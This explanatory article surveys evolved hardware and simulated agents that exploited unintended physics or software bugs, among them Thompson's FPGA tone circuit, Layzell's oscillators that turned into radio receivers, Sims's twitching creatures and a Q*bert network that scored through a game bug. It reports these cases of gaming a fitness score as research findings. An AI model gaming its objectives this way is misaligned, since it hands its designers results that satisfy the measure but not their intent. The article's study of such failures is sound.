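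He also suggests why the circuit may have become so small, even though the fitness function did not reward small circuits. Evolutionary algorithms of this kind tend to favour designs that most mutations do not harm. When fewer cells contribute to the behaviour, more of the possible mutations fall on cells that do not affect it.

### How the circuit timed a pulse

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson that he did not have "the faintest idea how it works". Feedback loops ran throughout the circuit, and he thought they might combine the signal with delayed versions of itself. Checking this was difficult because test equipment can reach only a small part of an FPGA. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, Layzell (1998) gives this as one reason he built his own board for such experiments. An oscillator evolved on that board later turned out to be a radio receiver.

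Thompson and Layzell published a detailed analysis of the tone circuit in 1999. They first treated the cells as ordinary logic gates and drew the corresponding diagram, which had three parts, A, B and C. In many of the gates, one input could determine the output alone. An AND gate, for example, gives 0 whenever either input is 0. When the tone was high, such gates blocked every feedback loop in A and B. Both parts stopped changing within 20 nanoseconds and stayed that way until the tone went low. Part C was a loop that held the output steady.

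When the tone went low, the loops in part A were free to oscillate. Parts B and C responded to roughly the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation, and the output had the correct value within 200 nanoseconds. Although the circuit had evolved on continuous tones, it responded correctly to one isolated pulse, and it ignored how long the input stayed low. It was therefore measuring how long the input stayed high in each cycle, either 50 or 500 microseconds.

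Part A oscillated differently after a long pulse than after a short one, but the logic diagram could not explain why. All three parts were at rest during the pulse, so nothing in the diagram could have recorded how long it lasted.

Thompson and Layzell first checked whether the circuit really was at rest. Its power consumption fell to the idle level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside one at a time and found no activity in the cases where the circuit still worked with the extra wiring. They also built a detector out of two spare cells to catch electrical spikes too short to observe from outside, and it detected none. They ruled out metastability, a condition in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1, and heating of the chip by its own current.

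They then tried to reproduce the circuit in a computer simulation and with separate small chips. Neither version could tell the tones apart, even though they extensively varied the simulation's delays and other electrical properties. The circuit evidently depended on some property of the FPGA. They guessed, but did not confirm, that this was parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of neighbouring parts of a chip to store electric charge. If some charge slowly builds up or leaks away while the input is high, the amount at the end depends on how long the pulse lasted, so part A starts to oscillate from a different state after a long pulse than after a short one.

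The circuit's ancestry supports the idea that the timing came from outside the logic. Thompson and Layzell traced the evolutionary run back to the first circuit that responded to frequency. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them had changed only details that should not matter in a digital design, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

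The unconnected cells all lay on or next to the path of the signals from part A to parts B and C, where small differences in delay were critical. Varying those delays in the simulation caused much the same faults as interfering with the cells did on the chip. The cells therefore fine-tuned the timing of nearby signals, and the memory of the pulse was a separate effect.

Nobody has identified the physical effect that recorded the pulse's length, but the rest of the mechanism is known. A circuit full of feedback loops might work for hours and then drift into some other behaviour, which evolution's five-second tests could not have detected. Thompson and Layzell considered such a failure highly unlikely because their analysis showed that this circuit returned to the same resting state whenever the input went high.

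### Temperature, position and other chips

A circuit that depends on the analogue properties of silicon should be sensitive to temperature, which changes resistance, capacitance and delays. Thompson tested the final circuit at three temperatures, measured on the chip's casing. He heated the chip with a nearby 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

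At 31.2 °C, the typical temperature during evolution, the output was a steady 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz. Between those frequencies it flickered between the two voltages, spending more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose. The original tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, were both well outside this range. Heating the chip moved the range to higher frequencies, and cooling moved it to lower ones. For a small fraction of the time, the output dropped to 0 volts for the 10 kHz tone at 43.0 °C and rose to 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone at 23.5 °C.

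The circuit therefore deteriorated gradually, and only outside the range of about 10 °C that the population had experienced during evolution. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only "in the specific temperature conditions in the lab", which is correct if it means that whole range but is easily read as a single temperature. Taubes goes further, saying that a change of a few degrees stopped the circuits from working. A 10 °C range is still narrow for an engineering product, since Davidson gives −20 °C to 80 °C as typical for a conventional microprocessor.

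To test how much the circuit depended on the silicon it evolved on, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 corner of the same chip, where the cells had the same design but slightly different physical properties. The fitness of the best circuit fell by about 7%. Another circuit, which had not been the best in the old position, came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new one. After 100 more generations, which took about seven hours, a circuit worked perfectly there.

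He then moved this new population back to the original corner. Again, the best circuit lost fitness and another worked perfectly. Because the circuits in the population differed slightly, some could work on slightly different silicon.

Moving the circuit to another chip is a harder test, because two chips are likely to differ more than two corners of the same chip. Taubes writes that a circuit from one chip would not work on another, but Thompson and Layzell themselves wrote in 1999 only that performance was degraded.

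Some of Thompson's other circuits came to depend on things outside the chip. Taubes describes circuits that somehow picked up the activity of the personal computer running the evolutionary algorithm. One of these circuits failed when Thompson slightly changed the program during a public demonstration.

Whether the tone circuit was an exploit is debatable. The chip's manufacturer had meant the cells to act as logic gates, but Thompson had set up the experiment so that evolution could use any physical effect it found, and he was pleased when it did. He did not, however, want a circuit that depended on one corner of one chip. His fitness function could not penalise this, because every test took place in the same corner at similar temperatures.

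### Evolving for several chips at once

To vary the conditions that the tests had held constant, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different production batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly on the others. The chips could run in parallel, so the tests would take no longer. He thought evolution might find a general solution more easily than a specialised one under these conditions, but warned that success was not certain, since no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

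Taubes reports that by 1998 Thompson was running a version with five chips, which he called the Evolvatron. The chips came from different factories, a few were the equivalent of factory rejects, and Thompson varied their temperatures drastically. He had told Davidson that evolution might produce a set of smaller circuits, each suited to part of the temperature range. If evolution found no solution, he planned to supply a clock signal without specifying how the circuit should use it.

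*On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and Thompson and Layzell's *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000) cover the work. In *Explorations in design space* (1999), Thompson was optimistic about evolving designs that conventional methods never consider. He described circuits that were both radically unconventional and practically useful as "in sight", which implies that the tone discriminator was not yet one of them.

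Engineers at NASA took a different approach to temperature, evolving separate circuits for different parts of the range. Tech Briefs describes an AND gate that evolved at 27 °C and became increasingly faulty as they heated it to 180 °C. They then evolved a new gate at 180 °C. To work over a very wide range, a device would switch between several such circuits. This avoids the search for one circuit that works at every temperature, but the device needs a way to detect when to switch, and each circuit is reliable only within its own range.

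### New attempts on modern chips

Xilinx had published the meaning of every bit in the XC6200's configuration memory, which let researchers mutate the bits directly. It stopped making the series soon after Thompson's experiments, and manufacturers kept the formats of later chips secret, and often encrypted them, for reasons of cost and security. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, argue that the loss of the chip was the main cause of the decline of this research. Others have blamed slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits.

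They resumed the work with the Lattice iCE40, an inexpensive FPGA whose configuration format hobbyists had worked out by 2015. First they tested whether supposedly identical chips still differ. They connected 96 blocks of cells in a ring, so that a signal would circulate, and loaded this hand-made design onto four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across the chips, a spread of about 6%.

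Next they evolved an oscillator, a task that Thompson had also set. The fitness function was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n the number of pulses that the circuit produced in one second. The best circuit reached a quarter of the maximum fitness after 70 generations and the maximum five generations later. However, its pulses came at irregular intervals, which the fitness function did not measure, and its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz between measurements.

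This circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's. On two other chips of the same model it produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at around 30 kHz. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to zero. The output recovered once the chip cooled. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes.

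These results confirm that evolved circuits can depend on one chip and its temperature, but they don't show that Thompson's circuit was more delicate than his figures suggest. The temperatures were further from normal than his, and the circuit tested was already unstable. The task was also stricter, because an oscillator with a fixed target loses fitness with any change in frequency, while a tone discriminator can tolerate a shift in its response as long as it still separates the two tones.

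Whitley and colleagues were still trying to evolve a tone discriminator on an iCE40 when they published. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that another attempt on an iCE40 succeeded, using a method that tested over 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier methods. This shows that a tone discriminator can be evolved on a chip other than Thompson's. The new circuit may time the tones differently from his, because the cells of the two chips differ in design.

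Hackaday's *Yo Dawg I Heard You Like FPGAs* (2019) describes how students at Cornell University built a copy of the old Xilinx chip's functions inside a modern FPGA. This makes it easier to load circuits and connect equipment. However, Thompson's original string of bits is unlikely to work on the copy, because the emulated cells reproduce the old chip's logic but not its stray capacitances. Thompson's own simulation had failed because it lacked some such property.

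Most engineers who evolve circuits today do so in simulation, because a manufacturer needs a design that works on every copy of a chip. Whitley and colleagues cite a case where fitting each chip separately was useful. Small manufacturing differences can make clock signals reach different parts of a chip at slightly different times. Eiichi Takahashi and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the timing after manufacture, so that each chip's settings compensated for its own flaws.

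## Oscillators that turned out to be radio receivers

Paul Layzell, who analysed the tone circuit with Thompson, also tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. He used ten transistors on a board he had designed and left out capacitors, the components that normally set an oscillator's frequency. Half of his 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating themselves, apparently because they picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them.

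*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes these circuits as devices that built their own sensors. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier example, a dish of chemicals that Gordon Pask trained to respond to sound in the 1950s. Pask was a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

### The evolvable motherboard

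Layzell called his board the evolvable motherboard. It held up to six smaller plug-in boards, which could carry anything from single transistors to complete integrated circuits. A triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches could connect these components in any combination. The genome specified which switches to close, and a computer could load a new circuit in less than a millisecond. Test equipment could reach all the connections between components.

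Many random circuits would connect the two sides of the power supply directly, so the board had to survive short circuits. Layzell arranged the power lines so that any short circuit passed through at least two switches. Each switch had a resistance of at least 50 ohms and could carry about 25 milliamperes. With a 2.5-volt supply, the current through two switches could not exceed 2.5 volts / 100 ohms = 25 milliamperes, which the switches could carry.

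The switches were meant only to make connections, but they were semiconductor devices. Each closed switch added a little resistance, capacitance and inductance, which could affect how a circuit worked.

In his first experiments on the board, Layzell evolved NOT gates, circuits whose output is high when the input is low and low when the input is high. One gate worked almost perfectly even though it had no connection to the 0-volt line, which it should have needed to complete the circuit. The current was instead flowing through the oscilloscope Layzell had attached to observe the output. An oscilloscope has a very high resistance, in this case 10 million ohms, so that it disturbs a circuit as little as possible, but the tiny current it let through was enough for this gate. The gate stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

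Bird and Layzell report that a simulation of the circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, which confirms the explanation. The gate did not depend on its particular transistors, since it scored almost the same when Layzell substituted others. A later NOT gate, which evolved with all ten transistors available, did not need the oscilloscope.

### Why the score rewarded noise

An ordinary oscillator keeps time by letting a capacitor discharge through a resistor. Lower frequencies require more capacitance or resistance, and large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip, so manufacturers usually put them outside it, which adds expense. Layzell wanted an oscillator that ran at precisely 25 kHz without any capacitors. The tone circuit had suggested that evolution could get the necessary delays from stray properties of the hardware.

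Loops of logic gates tend to oscillate by themselves, but a network of transistors oscillates only under precise electrical conditions, which a random circuit is extremely unlikely to meet. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary experiments that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude (the size of the voltage swings) of an oscillation. As in Thompson's early failures, there were no small improvements to select.

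He therefore rewarded the amplitude of any output, even if it was only noise. This was a reasonable first step, because an oscillator has to amplify its own signal to keep going. The full fitness function was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a is the average amplitude of the output and f is its average frequency, over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those readings, so the fraction rewards a steady frequency. A converter turned the frequency into a voltage that the computer could read, and k is its conversion factor. At the target frequency of 25 kHz, the converter produced 3 volts.

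A steady signal therefore scored 3 points for frequency at 25 kHz and 1.2 at 10 kHz. A signal that averaged 25 kHz but varied between 20 and 30 kHz during the test scored 2. If the formula counted amplitude in volts, a 50-millivolt signal added only 0.05 points. Amplitude mattered mainly at the start, when no circuit scored points for frequency.

British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz, and nearby circuits easily pick up its hum. The 60 Hz limit prevented a circuit from earning credit for that hum. Layzell had thus anticipated that a circuit might pick up a signal from its surroundings, but the limit excluded only low frequencies.

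In 10 of the 20 runs, evolution produced an oscillator that came within 1% of the target frequency and had an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware that reached their target frequency.

### Circuits that amplified radio waves

Some other circuits had high scores, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The 20 readings covered only 2 milliseconds, and the signals were apparently steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

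The fitness function may explain how this happened. At first, the reward for amplitude favoured circuits that amplified whatever reached them. The frequency converter responded only to signals of more than 10 millivolts, so a circuit earned nothing for a radio signal's frequency until it had amplified the signal past that level. It could then earn the much larger reward for a steady frequency. The score depended only on the output, so an oscillation picked up from a radio signal could earn as much as one that the circuit had generated.

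To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input with a very high impedance, or resistance to the flow of current. A radio wave moves very little charge in a short piece of metal, and a low-impedance input would let that charge drain away before it produced a measurable voltage. The metal tracks printed on the motherboard to connect components served as the aerial. They led to an open switch, which was there to keep components disconnected and had an impedance of at least 100 million ohms.

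The way some circuits responded to a person's hand was evidence of the high impedance. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board. It stayed high while the hand was there and fell if the person was connected to earth. The circuits were behaving like electrometers, which detect electric charge and also need an input that lets almost no current escape.

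The hand test supports one part of the explanation but does not identify the source of the signals. Bird and Layzell don't mention switching off the computers or shielding the board, either of which would have been a more direct test. They don't say how many circuits worked this way. They write cautiously that "it seems" the circuits had amplified signals from the air.

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that "cheated" by becoming a radio, although the original paper refers to several. Layzell told the magazine that he had reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", as he might when a child solved a familiar problem in an original way. The circuits were radios only in the sense that they received and amplified a signal. Neither the paper nor the article reports that they could tune to a station or recover sound from a broadcast.

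*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003), a longer account in the art and science journal *Leonardo*, wrongly implied when first printed that the researchers had built the radio themselves. After describing the need for an aerial and a high impedance, it continued "We achieved this". The journal's editors had introduced the mistake, and their correction changed the words to "The circuits achieved this".

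The radio is a clearer exploit than the tone circuit, which did distinguish the tones. Layzell wanted his circuits to oscillate, and a circuit that amplifies a computer's emissions is useless as an oscillator away from that computer.

### Soldering irons, switches and transistors

The successful oscillators depended on their surroundings too. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Layzell used high-quality power supplies and extensive filters against disturbances from the mains, but the circuits were apparently sensitive to tiny fluctuations that still got through.

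But when Layzell loaded the circuit onto the board again, it oscillated whether the soldering iron was on or off. Unplugging the iron had disturbed an oscillation that could not restart by itself.

When reloaded, the circuit oscillated only if the computer set the switches in the original order, even though the final connections were the same in any order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a charge left in a particular place, that only the original sequence produced. A list of the closed switches was therefore not enough to reproduce the circuit's behaviour.

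The oscillators also depended on individual transistors. Replacing them with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%, or 7.5 kHz for a 25 kHz oscillator, whereas the evolved circuits had come within 0.25 kHz of the target. Transistors of one type can differ greatly. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor whose current gain is typically about 350 but ranges from 200 to 800. Engineers deal with this by using designs that work with any gain above a certain minimum, which usually requires extra components. As with the tone circuit, every test used the same hardware, so selection did not favor circuits that tolerated such variation.

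Nobody has fully explained how the oscillators worked. Thompson had earlier evolved a slow oscillator in simulation that combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency to produce a slower beat, but measurements on a typical oscillator from the motherboard ruled out this method. Layzell also simulated a circuit with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real one, but the simulation did not oscillate. He had built the motherboard to make circuits easier to analyse, but the switches almost certainly played an important part, and test equipment could reach only their connections, not the circuitry inside.

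Other laboratories had similar experiences. Jason Lohn, who led an evolvable hardware group at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon about experiments in which researchers had accidentally powered a circuit through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms that become efficient specialists in unchanging environments. They expect general solutions only where conditions vary. In their view, restricting what evolution can use would make the circuits easier to understand, but it would also remove the chance of finding unconventional designs such as the radio.

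### Old parts with a new function

Bird and Layzell wanted to know how entirely new senses evolve. Their main example from biology is a bone that supported the gills of early fish, later propped up the jaw, and in land animals came to transmit vibrations to the inner ear. Two other bones of the mammalian middle ear were once part of the jaw joint. Evolution adapted these existing parts for hearing, much as Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit used the motherboard's tracks as an aerial.

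Bird and colleagues describe the neuroscientist Peter Cariani's three-level classification of machines, which helps explain why this is unusual in engineering. The simplest machines have fixed sensors and fixed responses. Machines at the next level can learn new responses, but only to what their existing sensors detect. The most flexible machines can also build new sensors or new ways of acting.

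Bird and colleagues compare the second level to forming new words from a fixed alphabet and the third to adding letters to it. The Lausanne robots would belong to the second level, because their response to blue light evolved while their sensors stayed the same. Cariani (1998) argues that a device becomes more independent of its designer the more it can choose what to distinguish in its surroundings.

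It is debatable whether the evolved radio belongs to the third level. The circuits responded to radio waves, which Layzell had given them no means of detecting. But the task did not reward them for sensing their surroundings, and they used the waves only as a ready-made oscillation. The radio's output did not guide anything, unlike an animal's hearing, which is useful because it can guide what the animal does.

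### Pask's electrochemical ear

Pask's device was closer to a sense organ, because he rewarded it for responding to sound. It was a dish of iron sulphate solution with several small platinum electrodes. When current flowed between the electrodes, threads of metallic iron grew where the current was strongest. The threads conducted better than the solution, so they carried more current and tended to persist. A thread that carried no current dissolved back into the acidic solution. Because the total current was limited, the threads competed for it, and over time they could form a stable network.

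*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, by Bird and Di Paolo (2008), describes how these networks adapted to interference. When Pask placed barriers in the dish, the threads grew over them. When he and his friend Stafford Beer, a fellow cybernetics researcher, cut out part of a thread, it grew back. The networks could also retain traces of their past. When the researchers changed the distribution of current, a new network slowly replaced the old one. When they restored the original distribution, the old network tended to return, and it did so faster the longer it had existed before the change.

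Beer recalled that one night in 1956 or 1957, he and Pask decided to see whether the dish could learn to respond to something it had no obvious way of detecting. They chose sound because sound waves could in principle affect a liquid. They hung a microphone out of an upstairs window to pick up early morning traffic in London's Baker Street. To train the dish, they measured its electrical response to the sound and rewarded it with more current. The reward allowed more growth but did not specify where the threads should grow. While Beer watched from the window, Pask studied the dish and told him, "It's growing an ear."

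Pask demonstrated his electrochemical devices in public in 1958. At a conference the following year, he said that the ear could tell a tone of about 50 Hz from one of about 100 Hz after roughly half a day of training. In the discussion printed with Pask's *The Natural History of Networks* (1960), he described the ear as a gap in the thread structure containing fine fibres that resonated with the sound. He also said he had made a magnetic sensor. Bird and Layzell add that another of his devices responded to changes in acidity.

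The evidence for this is thin. Pask told the conference that he could offer nothing more detailed than a "qualitative assertion" about the ear's performance. In recollections published in 2001, Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Bird and Di Paolo knew of no independent replication. Bird and his colleagues grew similar metal threads using copper sulphate, but growing threads is much easier than training them to distinguish tones.

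Pask set out to make a device that responded to sound and left only the form of the sensor open, whereas Layzell did not ask for a sensor of any kind. He discovered the radio only after wondering why a circuit with a poor signal had a good score.

### Three conditions for building a new sensor

From the two devices, Bird and Layzell derive three conditions that they believe a system must meet before selection can shape it into a new sensor:

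- It exists in the physical world.
- Its basic parts have no fixed function.
- Those parts are sensitive to many kinds of influence from their surroundings.

Pask's dish met the second condition because it started as raw material, and the motherboard met it because the circuits could use transistors and switches outside their normal operating ranges. The third condition explains how a device can use an influence that the experimenter has overlooked. Iron threads respond to temperature, vibration, magnetic fields and chemistry, whether or not anyone intends them as inputs. The first condition rests on the claim that a simulation cannot produce a new sensor.

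The three conditions are plausible but poorly tested. Bird and Layzell inferred them from what two successful devices had in common, and did not run experiments that removed one condition at a time. Meeting all three is also not enough to produce a new sensor, since the ten working oscillators evolved on the same board and under the same conditions as the radios but generated their own signal.

The radio may not have been the second device of its kind, either. According to Taubes, some of Thompson's circuits had already picked up the activity of the computer that controlled them. These circuits were earlier evolved receivers if the activity reached them through the air, but if it came through the wires connecting the computer to the chip, they had only used an existing input in an unintended way.

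### Later attempts to evolve sensors

Few researchers have followed up this work by letting physical sensors evolve. In *Metasensor*, Braccini (2024) attributes this mainly to the difficulty of building robots whose sensors can physically change. Most studies instead let an algorithm choose the number, position, range or type of ready-made sensors. Braccini cites 1996 experiments by Balakrishnan and Honavar in which robots performed best when their sensors and controllers evolved together. The best robots also used fewer sensors than were available, even though the score did not penalise extra ones.

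Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani (2005) kept a robot's sensors fixed but let it adjust how it encoded their readings. The robot continually adapted the encoding to the most frequent values to convey as much information as possible. Other researchers built a robot arm that could reshape its own tip by adding melted plastic adhesive. Like Pask's dish, the arm changed its physical structure, but Braccini considers the method expensive and too closely tied to one material and task to be generally useful.

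Pask's threads had to grow and dissolve to learn something new, but another approach uses an unusual material as the controller without changing its structure. Braccini describes work with networks of nanowires, extremely thin wires that form many connections with each other. Such a network can already respond to signals in many ways, so an algorithm can produce different behaviours by changing only which points receive signals from the robot's sensors and which points drive its motors.

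Braccini's own proposal, the metasensor, is an extra layer between a robot and its environment. It would contain various sensors that respond to as wide a range of signals as possible. One candidate sensor detects electric fields at frequencies from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. An adaptive program would search for useful ways to interpret these signals and pass the results to the robot's existing inputs. A robot with only light sensors, for example, would receive the results as light. This could change the behaviour of a robot whose control program is inaccessible or too expensive to replace.

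The 2024 paper describes the design but does not test it. A metasensor could find uses for signals that its designer had not considered, but it could detect only what its built-in sensors respond to. In Bird and colleagues' comparison, it would start with a much larger alphabet but would not necessarily be able to add letters. Braccini suggests that a hardware version might overcome this limit, and leaves the question to future experiments.

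## Virtual creatures and game players that exploited simulator errors

A simulated creature's world contains only what a program calculates, so the creature cannot pick up radio waves from a nearby computer, as Layzell's circuits apparently did. But the program only approximates physics, and a search can exploit its errors much as it exploits the quirks of a chip. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims described simulated creatures that had learned to swim and jump. Some earlier creatures had moved at impossible speeds by twitching, because the simulator gave them energy from nowhere. Later searches exploited errors in simulations of soft robots and aircraft brakes, and in the Atari game Q\*bert. Modern simulators have similar faults. In 2026 researchers described a four-legged robot that moved forward in simulation by jittering its feet, a method that did not work on the real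 machine.

### Bodies that fell over

Sims evolved his creatures' bodies and controllers together. Each body was made of rectangular blocks connected by joints, and a network of simple computing units turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. A typical population had 300 creatures, a fifth of which survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

Sims scored walking by a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that he had hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and moved by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

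Taller towers scored higher because toppling moved them farther. When a thin tower of height H topples about its base, its centre of mass moves sideways by H/2, so a 10-metre tower averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds without any controller, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. A mutation that lengthens a block raises the score immediately, whereas a working leg needs a suitable joint and a rhythm to drive it.

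The falling creatures obeyed the simulated physics, and a real tower would also pick up speed as it fell. The fault was in the score, which rewarded them for the energy their height gave them at the start. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before measuring its speed, running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking.

Peter Krcah later bred jumping creatures in a different simulator. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were motionless towers. He corrected for this by scoring how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, but some very tall creatures exploited the new score and did nearly ten times better than before. They had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked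 the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Sims had scored jumps by the height of a creature's lowest part. If the simulator checks which part is lowest at every moment, a motionless tower scores nothing and a toppling pole scores very little, because its head comes down as its foot goes up.

### Swimmers that gained energy by twitching

The swimmers exploited an error in the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims first calculated movement with the Euler method, which divides time into short steps and treats the speed and forces at the start of each step as constant until the next. This was accurate enough for ordinary movement, but errors built up when a body part moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

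A weight on a spring illustrates how the method can create energy. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting position and v its speed. The spring pulls it back with an acceleration of −ω²x, where a larger ω means a faster oscillation. One Euler step of length h gives the new values

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

For a weight of one unit, the energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

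E′ = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = (1 + (ωh)²) · E

A real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant, but here every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)². This factor is always greater than 1, so the errors never cancel out.

A weight on a spring shows why fast movement could gain so much more free energy than slow movement. If ωh is 0.01, 100 steps multiply the energy by 1.0001¹⁰⁰, an increase of about 1%. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast and the step length stays the same, ωh is 0.1, and 100 steps multiply the energy by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. This is only an illustration, since the swimmers had muscles instead of springs and lost energy to the water.

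The twitching parts may have been small because smaller parts could change direction faster. Sims limited the force at each joint according to the cross-section of the blocks it connected, while a block's mass depended on its volume, so smaller parts were stronger for their weight.

The simulator Sims described in 1994 used a more accurate method from the Runge–Kutta family, which calculates the forces several times within each step. It also estimated its own error and shortened the step when necessary. For the spring with ωh = 0.1, the standard fourth-order version of this method would reduce the energy by only about a millionth over 100 steps.

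Creatures bred for jumping exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Others moved by hitting themselves with paddles. In real physics, the forces between two parts of one body are equal and opposite, so a creature cannot propel itself like this.

Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, even one caused by rounding. He inspected the most successful creatures from each run, where movements that exploited such bugs would have been hard to miss. After he corrected the faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that did not break the laws of physics. His web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a video of "bloopers" that shows some of the unexpected methods of cheating.

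### Soft robots pushed out of the ground

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells and shorter ones for robots with more cells, which it treated as less stable.

The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator's time steps long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground before it detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force. The repeated sinking and pushing made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

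The push supplied energy because the cells had entered the ground without resistance. If a cell moves down at speed v and the simulator checks for collisions only once per time step of length h, the cell can sink by up to v × h before anything opposes it. If the ground acts like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a time step three times as long can supply up to nine times as much energy.

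Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the calculation of the step length. Lehman and colleagues do not say how the team found the problem, but the vibration is easy to see in pictures of the robots.

Modern simulators can also go wrong when objects touch. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated robot put a can in the right place, but the simulator then threw it out. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step, increasing its kinetic energy more than 12,000-fold, while no part of the robot was touching it. The robot had not learned to exploit this fault, and the test recorded a failure. A video would not reveal the cause, because the jump happens between two frames. The researchers now check every step for objects that start to move faster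 than gravity or contact with the robot can explain.

### A brake that registered no force

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design the control software for a system that stops aircraft as they land. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the braking pressure on the drums. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

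Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm and, when he found none, checked the simulator.

The evolved software produced forces too large for the simulator to store. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold numbers up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to 0. Similarly, an enormous force could register as zero in Feldt's simulator. The score depended on mechanical stress, so a force that would have wrecked the aircraft earned full marks. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but numbers in the usual floating-point format overflow to infinity, so the program may have converted the force to a whole number.

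They do not describe how Feldt repaired the calculation. He then proposed deliberately using evolution to find software bugs, which later researchers recognised as important early work in what became search-based software engineering.

### Game players that found bugs

Q\*bert is a game in which the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a neural network to play it using a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, let them play and combined the changes from the best 50. The network received the screen image as input, and its game score served as the fitness function.

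One network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the game kept awarding points instead of moving on to the next level. The score reached nearly a million before the time limit ended the game. The game's counter only went up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. Lehman and colleagues give the previous record for a computer player as about 24,000.

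The researchers saw this behaviour when they watched their networks play, but they did not know why the bug occurred. Lehman and colleagues report that the original developers of Q\*bert had not known about the bug, though they had worked on a different version of the game.

The exploit was unreliable. Each test game began with a random pause of up to 30 steps, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 games, although its average was 263,242. The other two training runs with these settings averaged only 16,673 and 5,137. An experimenter who had stopped after one run, or tested the network in a single game, could easily have missed the bug.

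Another Q\*bert player stopped trying to complete the level and repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid after it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points for a new one, which would be within the game's rules. Lehman and colleagues instead describe it as a known bug in which the game did not count the lost life.

In NERO, a game released in 2005, players trained robots by placing walls and other obstacles in their way. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game's physics engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went back to walking around walls.

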